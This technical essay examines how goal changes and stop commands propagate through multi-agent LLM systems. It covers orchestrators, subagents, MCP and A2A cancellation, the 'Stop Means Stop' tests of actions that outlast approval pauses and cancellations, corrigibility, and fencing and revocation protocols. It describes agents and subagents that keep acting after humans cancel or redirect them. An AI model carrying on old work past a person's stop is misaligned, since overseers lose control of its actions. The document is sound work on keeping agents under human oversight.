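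Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time checking plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, bold agents kept heading for holes that had disappeared, so cautious agents did better. The best policy depends on how fast the world changes and how much effort it takes to reconsider a plan, as in the PlanFence measurements.

Ideally, an agent would reconsider its plan exactly when doing so would change the plan. In the Tileworld, it has to guess when that is. When a human changes the goal, the message is a clear signal, so the agent can keep to its plan between messages and reconsider everything when one arrives. This works only if messages reach the agent promptly. If the software holds new messages until the end of a turn, the agent keeps to its old plan for the whole turn, even if the model would have reconsidered sooner.

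Comparing version numbers also avoids the tradeoff, because the agent reconsiders the plan only when an input has changed. In the live PlanFence tests, a new call to the model took about 0.6 seconds, so replanning before every action would have taken considerably longer than comparing versions.

### Plans without a recorded reason

Some practical systems based on these theories left out the explicit goal that the theories depend on, and stored only an event that triggers a procedure, or the procedure itself. This made the systems fast enough for changing environments, but an agent that stores only the procedure can't tell whether its goal has been achieved or has become impossible, or whether someone has withdrawn the reason for the goal.

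Many saved plans for language-model agents list steps without the reasons for them. Suppose a plan for a price rise includes "switch off the autumn discount", and a human then cancels the price rise. An agent that inherits the plan should drop this step if the orchestrator added it because a discount would confuse customers during a price rise, but keep it if the orchestrator added it because the autumn sale is ending anyway. The step is worded the same in both cases, so the agent can only guess. If the reason were written beside the step, the agent could decide by checking whether that reason still holds.

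PlanFence's links don't supply this kind of reason. They identify the version of the request that the planner used, which shows that the plan as a whole needs another look, but not which steps depended on the part of the request that changed. The model therefore has to make a new plan and may drop the autumn discount step along with the rest.

Checking version numbers can also reject a plan whose reason holds again. If the company changes its mind and restores the 8% price rise, the new instruction will have a new ID even if its text is identical to the original, so the old plan will fail the check. An agent that had kept the plan as inactive, with "the company is raising prices" as its condition, could reactivate it. An unnecessary replan usually wastes little effort, so this matters mostly for plans that took a lot of work.

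Saved plans can also outlast the task they were made for. In plan caching, software turns a completed plan into a template by removing details such as names and amounts, then adapts the template for similar requests so the model doesn't have to plan familiar work from scratch. A template from the price-rise mailing might list the steps "get the customer list, update the price page, send the message", and the software could reuse it for the renewal reminder because both tasks involve writing to every customer.

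The version check might not catch the leftover price-page step. The model would be adapting the template to the current request, so the new plan would link to that request and pass the check (F = H), even though the step came from the old goal through the template. To detect this, the application would also have to record the template as an input, and somebody would have to revise the template once the price rise was cancelled. A more direct fix would be to store a condition with each step. "Update the price page, if prices are changing" would do no harm in a template for renewal reminders.

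## Subagents that keep running after the goal has changed

Suppose the orchestrator has made a new plan and removed every step that changes a price. The billing subagent it started earlier is still raising fees, because a subagent works from its own task message and doesn't read the orchestrator's plan.

### What the subagent knows

The task message might read: "For each account on this list, set the monthly fee to the new amount. Report when finished." This message is fine for the original job, but it gives no reason for the change, so the subagent has no condition to recheck. It also doesn't mention the person who wanted the change.

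For Claude Code, Anthropic advises putting any decisions a subagent needs in its task message. That covers decisions the person has already made, but here the person called off the price rise after the message was sent.

Saving the correction to memory may not help either. An OpenClaw subagent's context includes one file of standing instructions but not the memory file, according to *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*. A new goal also leaves the subagent's permissions unchanged. In Docker's *background agents*, a subagent's tools inherit the permissions of the parent's session, and Vellum's *Subagent* describes a similar rule. So no permission check will stop the billing subagent from raising the next fee.

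### Sending a change to a running subagent

Products differ in what a parent agent can send a subagent after launching it. Docker gives the parent five tools for background agents: start one, list them all, show one's output, stop one, and wait for some to finish. None of these can send a new instruction to a running subagent, so to redirect one, the parent has to stop it and start another.

Other products have a channel for messages. In Claude Code, a subagent with the messaging tool starts with a list of the other named agents in the session that it can write to. Everruns, a smaller product, has a tool that lets a parent send a message to redirect a running subagent and, optionally, stop it once the message has arrived. In Vellum, a conversation can message the subagents it started, but no other conversation can contact or stop them. A person who opened a new conversation to call off the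 price rise therefore couldn't reach the billing subagent from there.

Even with a channel to the subagent, a correction may arrive too late. A subagent runs its own loop, so, like the orchestrator, it can probably read messages only between actions. If the billing subagent changes one account's fee per tool call, it could read the correction after the next account. If it changes all 400 with a single script, it may not read the correction until the script has finished.

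The parent also has to write a message that makes sense to a subagent that has seen none of the conversation. "Scrap the price rise" would be unclear to a subagent whose task never mentioned a price rise. A better message would be "Stop changing fees. Restore the old fee on every account you have changed, and list those accounts." The parent has to word the message separately for each subagent, since the drafting subagent should keep writing but about something else.

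### What happens to subagents when the parent stops

If the person stops the orchestrator instead of sending it a correction, what happens to the subagents depends on the product and on how the person stops it. OpenClaw documents this in unusual detail:

| Event | Effect on the subagents |
| --- | --- |
| The person types the stop command in the parent's chat | OpenClaw clears the chat's queues and cancels the active subagents at every level |
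| A program aborts one particular run of the parent | OpenClaw cancels the subagents that belong to that run |
| A program aborts the chat without naming a run | They continue |
| The parent finishes, yields or times out | They continue |
| The server restarts | Interrupted subagents can resume in their old sessions |

The billing subagent keeps working after the orchestrator times out, though a person who sees the timeout might reasonably assume the whole job is over. Restarting the server is also a poor way to clear old work, because the registry keeps each subagent's original task, but an explicit stop remains in force after a restart.

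Even the stop command does not end commands that an agent deliberately started in the background, which run independently of the agent. A fee-changing script started this way could keep running after both the orchestrator and the billing subagent had stopped.

When OpenClaw can't cancel every subagent, it reports an error with the number it stopped and the number it failed to stop. This is better than a plain "stopped" because the person learns that something is still running and can try again.

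A status display can also show subagents as running after they have stopped. In *Zombie "Working" subagent tasks cannot be stopped or dismissed*, Cassio_Sasaya reported that the coding tool Cursor kept listing subagents as working after their transcripts showed that they had ended. Neither the stop buttons nor a restart removed them. The problem began when the user interrupted a subagent with a new message, and Cursor's staff replied that their developers had run into it too. Someone trying to redirect the system would conclude from this display that old work was still running when none was.

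### Actions that outlast a stop

The single-author preprint *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether the stop controls in software for building agents prevent further actions. It covered LangGraph and its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

Developers usually assume four things about these controls, although the vendors don't formally promise them:

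- While a run waits for a person's approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
- An action the person rejects never happens.
- When a run resumes after a pause, it doesn't repeat actions it has already taken.
- Once the software reports that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, the run has no further effects.

Khan tested these assumptions without a language model, so any failure had to come from the software rather than a model's poor judgment. He wrote very small workflows in which each action was just an entry in a log, and decided in advance which entries would count as a failure.

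He called one failure the sibling leak. When one of a workflow's parallel branches asks for approval, only that branch pauses, so an action on another branch can still take effect while the person is deciding. Suppose the orchestrator asks "May I publish the new price page?" on one branch and emails customers on another. The person answers "No, there is no price rise", but the emails have already gone out.

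The other failures were actions repeated after a pause, actions that took effect after a cancellation (Khan calls these orphans), and actions that took effect after a timeout.

| Framework | During an approval pause | Repeated on resumption | After cancellation | After a timeout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
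| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval step before actions | No result | Yes, on a worker thread | Reports the timeout only after the action |

A worker thread is a part of a program that runs separately while the main part waits for it. Cancelling the run ends the wait, but the thread continues and completes its action. In three of the Python frameworks, Khan also tested tools written so that Python could interrupt them, and these stopped cleanly. In JavaScript, even that kind of tool continued. Whether a cancelled subagent stops can therefore depend on how one of its tools is written, which neither the person nor the orchestrator is likely to know.

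The repeated actions occur because LangGraph resumes a run by restarting the interrupted step from the beginning, so any action in that step before the approval request happens twice. LangGraph's documentation mentions this. Khan tested it with an approval, but the step would presumably also restart if the person replied with a new goal, and the repeated action would then serve the old goal.

The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids one problem by refusing to set a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt. (LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no timeout setting for a whole run in the versions Khan tested, so he used an ordinary Python deadline.)

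Khan also tested Temporal, a system that companies use for long-running jobs. A task that sent regular reports to Temporal's server received its cancellation that way and stopped before acting. Without those reports, the same task acted after the caller had already received notice of the cancellation.

### How often the sibling leak happens with real models

The tests without a model show that the leak is possible. To find out whether it happens in practice, Khan ran live models on tasks he had written that each paired a consequential action, such as a refund, with harmless lookups. The leak can occur only if the model requests the action and a lookup in the same turn. Across ten tasks, GPT-4o did this in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

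He then chose three tasks that tended to produce this pattern and ran four models 300 times each in a real LangGraph workflow. The action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B and 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The fourth model, from DeepSeek, never made the two requests together. Whenever another model did, the action went ahead before the person could decide.

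That last result depends on the structure of Khan's workflow, which put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. In a separate test with 1,000 random workflows, all 577 actions that ran in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, but none of the 363 actions placed after the request did. A developer can keep an action from taking effect during the pause by putting the approval request directly before it, but other actions that run in the same step as the request will still take effect.

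The leak also seems less common in ordinary use than 215 in 1,200. Khan examined two models on a public benchmark of customer service for a shop and an airline, and they mostly took one consequential action at a time. None of the 71 batches that included such an action also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o combined two consequential actions in 9 of its 52 batches, and the Claude model never did.

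But the results depend on the kind of task. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks that required two separate actions, such as releasing software and announcing the release, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. "Raise the fees and tell the customers" also requires two separate actions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B date from 2024, so these rates are a weak guide to current models.

Khan also searched public bug reports for similar failures and found 13 clear cases. In one, a LlamaIndex process ran to the end after someone had cancelled it. None of the reports described an action that went ahead on a parallel branch while a person was deciding, though the person might well not have noticed such an action.

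He built SoundGate, a separate program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. It holds actions while a decision is pending and refuses actions from cancelled runs. None of the 1,200 runs leaked when their actions went through it. This works only if developers route every action through the gate. SoundGate also responds to cancellations and rejections, not to changes of goal. If the person types "there is no price rise" and nobody cancels the billing subagent, nothing triggers the gate to refuse the next fee change.

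### Why cancellation is only a request

An orchestrator and a subagent that run on different computers or belong to different companies communicate through a shared protocol. In one such protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program called a client uses tools on a server. Under MCP's current draft, a server that receives a cancellation should stop the work, but it may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognize the request, has already finished, or can't cancel that kind of work.

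Some outdated work is unavoidable because a cancellation takes time to arrive, and the work can finish in the meantime. According to Model Context Protocol, a cancellation in its Ruby toolkit can even reach the server before the request it is meant to cancel. The server may ignore the cancellation as unknown, then start the work when the request arrives. The request appears as "cancelled" to the program that made it, whether or not the server does the work.

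MCP has separate rules for long jobs, which suit subagents better. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension in which the server returns a task ID immediately and the client checks on the job later. The client has three operations:

- **Get** returns the task's status and, once the task is complete, its result.
- **Update** sends answers to questions that the server has asked.
- **Cancel** tells the server that the client wants the task to end.

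None of these is meant for changing the goal. A client could try to put "use the old fees instead" in an update, but a server should ignore any response to a request it hasn't made. Unless the server requests relevant input, the client has to cancel the task and start another to change the work.

The server must acknowledge a cancellation, but it doesn't have to stop the work. The task may still have the status "working" after the acknowledgement, and it may later become "completed". The acknowledgement is empty, so the client can't tell from it how far the work has got.

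The client is also allowed to delete its records of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, without checking the status again. That saves storage, but it is a bad idea for the billing work, because if the server changes 50 more fees after the orchestrator deletes the task ID, the orchestrator has no easy way to find out. A redirected agent should keep checking until the task reaches a final status, and then inspect the accounts directly.

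Under an earlier, experimental version of these rules, which still appears in Model Context Protocol's *Class CancelMcpTaskRequestParams*, a server was expected to try to stop the task but had to mark it as cancelled either way. The status could therefore be "cancelled" while the work continued. The July 2026 revision moved tasks to a separate extension, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The new rules guarantee less, but they no longer require a server to report a cancellation that hasn't happened.

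Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for communication between agents, including agents from different suppliers. Its operation for cancelling a task doesn't guarantee that the task will stop. According to pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, which documents a software library for A2A, the server will attempt to cancel the task but may fail because the task has already finished or doesn't support cancellation. A2A has a dedicated error for tasks that don't support cancellation. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the same operation, tells developers to expect no more updates about a cancelled task "if supported". The orchestrator would also see no updates if the work continued silently, so a lack of updates doesn't show that the task has stopped.

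The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is designed for agents that cooperate without access to each other's internal workings, so the orchestrator can't look inside another company's agent to find out which of its parts still have the old goal. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the same limit in terms of governance in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. An organisation can reach every agent when it runs them all itself, but not when it shares an environment with agents that other organisations run.

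Some programs do only one thing at a time, so they can't read a cancellation message until their current job is done. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects agents to code editors, makes cancellation optional for this reason.

For these reasons, an acknowledged cancellation doesn't prove that the old work has ended. A stronger protocol could require servers to report when the work stopped and what had been done by then, but some actions, such as sending an email, still couldn't be undone.

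### Reports of work done for the old goal

Suppose nobody managed to stop the billing subagent. Twenty minutes after the redirection, the orchestrator receives its report: "All 400 accounts updated successfully." The report is accurate, and the subagent did the task it was given, but nothing in the report shows that the work is outdated.

The orchestrator should treat the report as a record of changes to reverse. It could mistakenly count the report as progress and move on to the next step of a price rise that isn't happening, or discard it as irrelevant and leave 400 customers with the wrong fee.

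MCP's general rule is that a client should ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled the request. This keeps old results out of new work, but the ignored response may be the only record of what the server did. It would be safer to save the late response for the cleanup while keeping it out of the orchestrator's normal flow of results.

OpenClaw keeps trying to deliver a finished subagent's result when the parent is unavailable, and a suspended delivery expires only after seven days, so a result can arrive very late. An explicit stop also cancels any follow-up turn the result would have triggered, but OpenClaw keeps the result for inspection. This is close to the right way to handle old work, but it happens only if somebody uses the stop command.

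The preprint *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents deal with reports that arrive while they are working. Its 200 tasks come from existing benchmarks and cover eight situations, including late, conflicting and duplicate reports. The main agent delegates parts of each task to subagents and continues its own work while they run. A controller holds each report until the main agent reaches a suitable point, so that a report meant to be outdated is outdated when it arrives.

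In one of the tasks about outdated reports, the agent negotiates a purchase. It has already saved an agreement for $42 when an older offer arrives. The correct response is to keep the agreement.

For each such event, Zeng and colleagues calculated a response score:

score = 100 × (P + Q) / 2

Q measures whether the final result is right, from 0 to 1. P is the average of up to four marks for the agent's conduct: whether it made the necessary changes, preserved valid work, avoided forbidden changes and checked the result. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra added some late requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals but never properly checked the revision, so P was 2/3. The proposal was still correct, so Q was 1 and the score was 83.3.

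The nine agents' average scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash High to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. Programs that Zeng and colleagues wrote specifically for each event scored between 96 and 99, so the tasks were solvable.

On outdated reports, the agents averaged 40.2, the third-best result among the eight situations. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53.4 and Gemini 3 Flash High scored 13.8. These scores suggest that an orchestrator can't be relied on to handle an outdated report correctly without help. The average doesn't mean that agents accepted 60% of the outdated reports, because an agent could lose points by skipping a check, and it scored zero if it finished the task before the report arrived.

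Duplicate reports were much harder, with an average of 8.6. In these cases, a report the agent has already used arrives again, and the agent should do nothing. In a redirected system, a repeated "fees updated" message might lead the orchestrator to reverse the changes twice. The second reversal would be harmless if it only restored a fee to $50, but it could also issue a second refund.

Zeng and colleagues also compared two ways of delivering reports. The main agent completed 26.0% of tasks on average when it received each report as it came in, and 29.7% when it waited for all the subagents and received the reports together. All nine agents did worse with separate delivery, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points. The subagents started over in each condition, so some of the difference may come from variation in their work. Waiting would be a bad way to handle a change of goal, since every subagent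 would finish its old job before the main agent looked at any of the results.

Telling three of the agents to rebuild their remaining plan after every report raised the response score by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and required 7.5% to 10.2% more calls to the models. It isn't clear whether the agents failed to rebuild their plans or rebuilt them badly.

In these tasks, newer information had made the old reports outdated, whereas in a redirection a person has changed the goal. A redirection might be easier to handle because the orchestrator has received an explicit message. It might also be harder, because a report may be accurate and up to date but describe work the person no longer wants.

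### Who should pass the change on

The orchestrator is the natural choice to tell the subagents that the goal has changed. It received the person's message, it can identify the subagents it started, and in a product like Vellum no other conversation can reach them. A theory of teamwork supports this choice and explains why the orchestrator is still responsible for telling them after it changes its own goal.

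Under Cohen and Levesque's account of individual commitment, an agent can drop a goal as soon as it believes the reason for it has gone. In *Teamwork* (1991), they extended the account to groups. Let p be the shared goal, such as "all 400 customers pay the new fee", and let q be the reason for it, "the company is raising prices". If B stands for what one agent believes and MB for what the whole team mutually believes, the difference is roughly this:

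- An agent working alone may drop p once B(not q).
- A team may drop p once MB(not q).

The same applies if p has been achieved or has become impossible. Mutual belief that q is false requires every member to believe it, to believe that the others believe it, and so on.

Between those two points, one member knows that the goal is pointless and the others don't. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, that member stops pursuing it but takes on the new goal of making the change known to the whole team. They give the example of a driver who leaves a convoy without telling the others and so lets them down, which a driver turning off in ordinary traffic doesn't do.

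Whichever agent first learns that the goal has changed should pass the news on, even if it isn't the orchestrator. If the price-page subagent finds a notice on the company's website that the price rise is cancelled, it should stop editing and tell the orchestrator, which can tell the billing subagent.

Current subagents often aren't a team in this sense. The billing subagent hasn't been given the shared goal, the reason for it, or a list of the other agents working on it, so it lacks the information it would need to detect that q has become false and inform the other members. Developers can supply some of this in the task message, for example: "This is part of an 8% price rise. If you find evidence that the rise is off, stop and tell the main agent." No system can establish mutual belief in the strict sense through messages that might get lost, but an acknowledgement from each subagent is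 a practical substitute.

A change of goal travels more slowly and less reliably when it has to pass through a chain of subagents. OpenClaw allows subagents five levels deep by default. As an invented example, if the orchestrator and each level that forwards the change take 4 minutes to read it and pass it on, the lowest level receives it after 20 minutes. If each handover has a 95% chance of success, independently of the others, the change reaches the lowest level only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Each level may also reword the message. It therefore helps if the software delivers the change directly to every subagent. OpenClaw already does something similar with its stop command, which reaches every level without any model passing it on.

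Each subagent needs a different new instruction, so software can't handle the change of goal alone. It makes sense for the software to pause all the subagents and for the orchestrator to decide what each should do next.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives a reason to settle this before starting any subagents. A corrigible AI system is one that cooperates with people's attempts to correct it or shut it down. One of the paper's requirements is that people must still be able to do so when the system creates new subsystems. A corrigible agent should therefore create other agents only if they are corrigible too. Otherwise, it could accept every correction itself while the agents it had created continued regardless.

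"Corrigibility" (2015) examines the incentives of an imagined agent with a shutdown button. It looks for a goal that would lead the agent to let people press the button and to build the same shutdown behavior into any agents it created. None of the designs it considers meets all of its requirements. A billing subagent left running after a person changes the task is a much simpler case, because it would probably stop if it received the message. Its incentives don't need to change, but the system still fails the requirement that shutdown carry over to subagents if the subagent can't receive a correction.

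When an orchestrator divides up the work, it can give less at a time to any subagent that it can't message or reliably stop. For example, instead of handing all 400 accounts to one billing subagent, it could hand out 20 at a time and check the person's latest instruction before each batch. At most 20 accounts would then get the wrong fee after the orchestrator learned of the change, even if the subagent never heard about it.

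## Carrying a goal change to every part of the system

Small batches limit how much one subagent can do with an old goal, but the queue, the saved plan and the memory store still need their own fixes. If these fixes run at different times, one part of the system can undo another's fix. For example, the billing subagent might save a note about the price rise after the orchestrator has corrected the memory store. The system therefore needs to apply the fixes in a set order that covers all its parts.

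Two techniques from distributed computing make this easier. An epoch is a number that increases with each goal change, and every task, message, plan and note is labeled with the epoch in which it was made. A fence is a check, run just before an action takes effect, that rejects work from an outdated epoch. For example, if the mail gateway's fence is set to epoch 2, it rejects any email labeled epoch 1, even if the worker sending that email never received the goal change.

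### The procedure

The order below draws mainly on *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a preprint that covers shutting down one line of an agent's work, and on the server software that Zhang and colleagues built at NVIDIA. Neither work tests the whole sequence when a human changes the goal.

1. Write the new goal to one authoritative record. If two parts of the system can each declare a current goal, workers can follow different goals and all appear up to date. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), a preprint, likewise requires a single writer or some agreement protocol to settle who is in charge.
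2. Raise the epoch in the same transaction, so that no part can read the new goal with the old number.
3. Stop issuing work under the old epoch. From this moment no scheduler, orchestrator or subagent may create, delegate or enlarge a task for the old goal.
4. Notify the parts. This saves wasted work, but the later steps must hold even if a notice gets lost.
5. Put up a fence at every point of effect.
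6. Sort the old work into what to drop, what to keep and what to alter.
7. Account for messages in transit, meaning work that one part has sent and no other part has yet reported receiving.

Steps 2 and 3 don't stop work that already exists. A queued email can still go out until the mail gateway installs its fence, and different gateways will install theirs at different times. Zhu and Wang accept this gap and make the system record it. Each gateway logs the order in which it accepted work and installed its fence, so nobody has to compare clocks on different computers. The gateway then issues a receipt for each relevant item it accepted before the fence.

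Fencing comes before sorting because sorting may need a model to read hundreds of tasks, and the old work would continue in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues use the same order in their server, with the rule "revoke first, preserve second".

### The price rise, step by step

Suppose the person calls off the price rise at 10:00, when 80 of the 400 emails have gone out. The software writes the new goal to the record and raises the epoch from 1 to 2. The mail gateway's fence takes effect 15 seconds after the person's message. At 20 emails a minute, five more false notices go out in that time, so 85 customers need a correction and 315 emails are still unsent.

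The billing gateway takes 20 seconds to register the goal change. By then the billing subagent has changed 41 fees, and the gateway refuses the 42nd with the error "This goal has ended; stop and report." The error also serves as a notice if the subagent missed the first one.

The orchestrator can now sort the work without more of it going out through these two gateways. It drops a task by leaving it behind the fence and deleting it once its record is no longer useful. It keeps a task by checking that the task serves the new goal and then stamping it with epoch 2. It alters a task by creating a new one under epoch 2, such as a renewal reminder to the same address. The new task should have its own ID, so that a late report about the price-rise email isn't mistaken for one about the reminder.

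The only item still missing is a reply from an outside payment company. The billing subagent sent it ten fee changes just before the goal changed, and the orchestrator has to keep that entry open until the company reports whether it made them. The reminders don't have to wait for this reply, because the mail gateway already rejects the old emails.

### Orphans, leases and counting replies

Engineers faced parts of this problem long before language models. Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Remote Procedure Call* (1981), dealt with programs that run a procedure on another computer and wait for its result. If the calling computer crashes, the procedure may keep running. Nelson defined an orphan as a remote call with a direct or indirect caller on a crashed machine, so any call an orphan makes is also an orphan.

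In his extermination algorithm, each machine keeps two lists in storage that survives a crash: the machines it has called and the machines that have called it. After restarting, it sends every machine on the first list an order to kill the work done on its behalf, and those machines pass the order to any they have called in turn. It then notifies the machines on the second list that it crashed. Two machines recovering at once could wait for each other forever, so the algorithm has them continue independently and passes along the names of the recovering machines to prevent an endless loop.

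The caller must add a machine to the list before calling it. An entry that stays too long only causes an unnecessary kill order, but a missing one leaves an orphan that nobody will look for. An orchestrator should likewise record a subagent before starting it.

Nelson also discussed expiration and reincarnation, which uses epochs. He presented all of these as unimplemented designs. Extermination also assumes that nothing needs the orphan's results, but a redirected orchestrator is still running and may need some of them, such as the customer list.

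Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, addressed a different risk, a part that can't be reached. A lease gives its holder a right for a limited time. In their file system, a computer with a lease on a file may use its own copy without asking the server. Anyone who wants to change the file must wait until every leaseholder agrees or its lease runs out. The holder has to stop a little early, because the lease took time to arrive and the clocks may disagree:

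t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε).

Here t_s is the term the server granted, t_c is the part the holder can rely on, m_prop is the message's travel time, m_proc is the time each end needs to process it, and ε allows for clock error. For a file that only one computer used, their model predicted that a 10-second lease would cut checking traffic to 10% of the level without leases, and that longer terms would save little more.

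An orchestrator could issue leases on a goal in the same way. A mail worker that had to renew its lease every ten seconds would send at most three or four more emails after losing contact, even if no correction ever reached it. The system should still stop issuing old work immediately and use expiry as a backstop, because waiting for leases to expire would prolong work on the old goal. The drawback of leases is that a network failure also stops work that is still wanted.

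Neither method shows when all the old work has finished. In 1980, Dijkstra and Scholten published an algorithm that does this for a computation that starts at one process and spreads to others by messages. Each process delays its reply to the message that set it working until it is idle and has received a reply to every message it sent. Once the starting process is idle and has all its replies, no process can still be running and no message can still be in transit. In the price rise example, the billing subagent would delay its reply until all its helpers had replied.

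After a redirection, checking whether every process is idle does not show whether the old goal can still have effects. Zhu and Wang point out that a timer, a credential or a prepared payment can still cause an effect when every process is idle. A process may also be busy for a good reason unrelated to the old goal.

### Three signs that the work has stopped

Zhu and Wang want a certificate that the permission behind one instruction can no longer produce an effect. They call the source of that permission an "authorization root" and the certified state "root-scoped quiescence." Their subject is permission, but the idea also applies to goals if the software issues a separate permission for each goal.

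Here is their central counterexample, applied to the price-rise case. Before the redirection, the billing subagent puts a fee change in the payment company's queue and reserves a place in the company's overnight billing run. The orchestrator then cancels the subagent and gets a receipt for the cancellation, revokes its credential, and sees its process exit. All three observations are accurate, but the queue had already accepted the fee change and the overnight run may never check the credential again, so the new fee can still take effect overnight.

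| Sign | What it establishes | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancellation receipt | The other side accepted or attempted the cancellation | Work under way, tasks it created, messages already passed on |
| Process exit | One process has ended | Remote jobs, timers, credentials, queued messages |
| Revoked credential | The issuer no longer accepts that credential | Work accepted earlier, credentials derived from it, effects that don't check it |

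Combining the three doesn't help, because they all miss the same accepted fee change. Someone has to follow the work to the place where it could take effect.

### Work with an independent justification

A job started under the billing subagent should keep running after the redirection if someone else still needs it. Suppose the price-rise mailing started a job that checks customers' addresses, and another manager has separately asked for the same check. Stopping everything below the billing subagent would stop that check too.

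For each job, Zhu and Wang record every minimal set of permissions that would justify it. If A is the price-rise permission and B is the other manager's, the address check has the sets {A} and {B}, because either permission is enough. A refund that needs both A and finance approval F has only the set {A, F}, so it loses its justification when A ends. The system also records which set each job is currently using.

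A job x that has been using the retired permission a may continue under another set W′ only if

W′ ∈ Σ(x), a ∉ W′, and every permission in W′ is current,

where Σ(x) is the collection of sufficient sets for x. The software must authorize the job afresh and switch sets in one indivisible step. The existence of B alone changes nothing until that happens. Otherwise a worker serving two managers could finish the cancelled job under the first manager's authority and claim the second as cover.

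*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes a similar rule in a system called VERA, which lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent authorization path remains. Zhu and Wang add a check on what the job has already sent elsewhere under the old permission.

The switch must leave the remaining operation exactly as it was, so it covers only work that will be kept unchanged. Changing the permission attached to a price-rise email can't turn it into a renewal reminder. Raising the epoch doesn't by itself authorize the reminder either, so the system needs a separate grant to send it.

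### Messages in transit and the three verdicts

Suppose the orchestrator asks the mail service and the payment company whether either has old work left. The mail service finds its outgoing queue empty, then sends the payment company a request a moment later. The payment company checks its incoming queue just before the request arrives. Both accurately report an empty queue, but neither report includes the request in transit.

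Zhu and Wang give every handoff a unique ID. When the old permission ends, the system freezes the list T of handoffs already made under it. Each then needs one final outcome: the receiver accepted it into a job that the system is tracking, a fence rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. The books balance when

{IDs sent} = T = {IDs with a final outcome}.

Comparing totals isn't enough, because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out.

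The protocol then gives one of three verdicts:

- Quiescent: every registered place has its fence, every old job has an accepted ending or a new justification, and every handoff is accounted for.
- Not-Quiescent: the checker has found something still open, such as the ten fee changes if records show that they are waiting at the payment company.
- Indeterminate: there is no known open work, but some evidence is missing or contradictory, as when the payment company simply doesn't answer.

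A job known to be open determines the verdict even if evidence is missing elsewhere, and waiting alone never turns either of the last two verdicts into the first. This would be a useful model for what an agent system shows a person after a redirection. "Stopped" and "no reply yet" call for different responses, and an interface with only "running" and "stopped" can't show "no reply yet" correctly.

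For some services, a checker can never safely give the first verdict, that the old work is over. For example, an outside payment company may offer neither a complete list of its pending work nor a fence. The orchestrator then can't tell whether nothing from the old goal remains or a delayed job will raise a fee tonight. Any checker must respond the same way in both cases, so it can be wrong about the delayed job if it ever certifies that the work is over, and it misses the case where nothing remains if it never does. Better software can't remove this limit, but a trustworthy expiry time or another way to inspect the effect could supply the missing evidence. Without that evidence, the verdict stays at Indeterminate.

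### A small test of late effects

Zhu and Wang built a version of the protocol on one machine and ran 17 prepared cases. In the main comparison, they intervened only after a worker process confirmed that it had scheduled an effect. The worker acknowledged a cancellation but then still presented the scheduled effect, much as an email process might acknowledge a stop request and still send the email it was handling.

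| Intervention | Runs | Late effects accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancellation only | 2 | 2 |
| Cancellation, with the old permission retired but no fence | 1 | 1 |
| Cancellation, with the old permission retired and a fence | 2 | 0 |

Events happened in the same order each time, so the fence made the difference. The fence also held in one run where the software restarted and in another where a second process had loaded its information before the change. In another case, the system admitted two effects before the fence was in place and gave its positive verdict only after it had a receipt for each.

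All 17 cases ended as the authors had specified, and a separately written checker agreed. The checker also rejected all 44 records that the authors had falsified and resealed to look intact. The tests show that the software follows its design, but they don't provide a failure rate for real systems, because the effects were harmless log entries and no outside service or language model was involved. The general guarantee comes from a proof, which holds only if its assumptions do, including that the list of places where effects can happen is complete.

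### RETIRE: withdrawing permission before releasing resources

A goal change also has to reach the server that runs the language model. Servers usually tie both resources and permission to publish output to a single request. RETIRE, the system by Zhang and colleagues, ties resources, such as memory and a place in the schedule, to the request, but ties permission to publish to an execution version, identified by an epoch. After a redirection, the old version can lose that permission at once while its memory remains in use for a while.

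Aborting a request doesn't recall output that has already entered a delivery queue. In 18 trials with vLLM, a widely used model server, programs received a total of 170 outdated tokens after the abort. RETIRE checks the epoch again as each piece of output leaves the queue, and no outdated tokens reached the programs.

The handover has five stages:

1. Advance raises the epoch, and the server starts rejecting output from the old version.
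2. Fence stops the server from launching more old computation and confirms that existing computation can no longer write to memory that the new version will use.
3. Align finds the longest opening stretch of text that the old and new contexts share and that the server has finished processing.
4. Resume starts the new version from the stored results for that stretch.
5. Reclaim frees the remaining old memory later, without delaying the new version.

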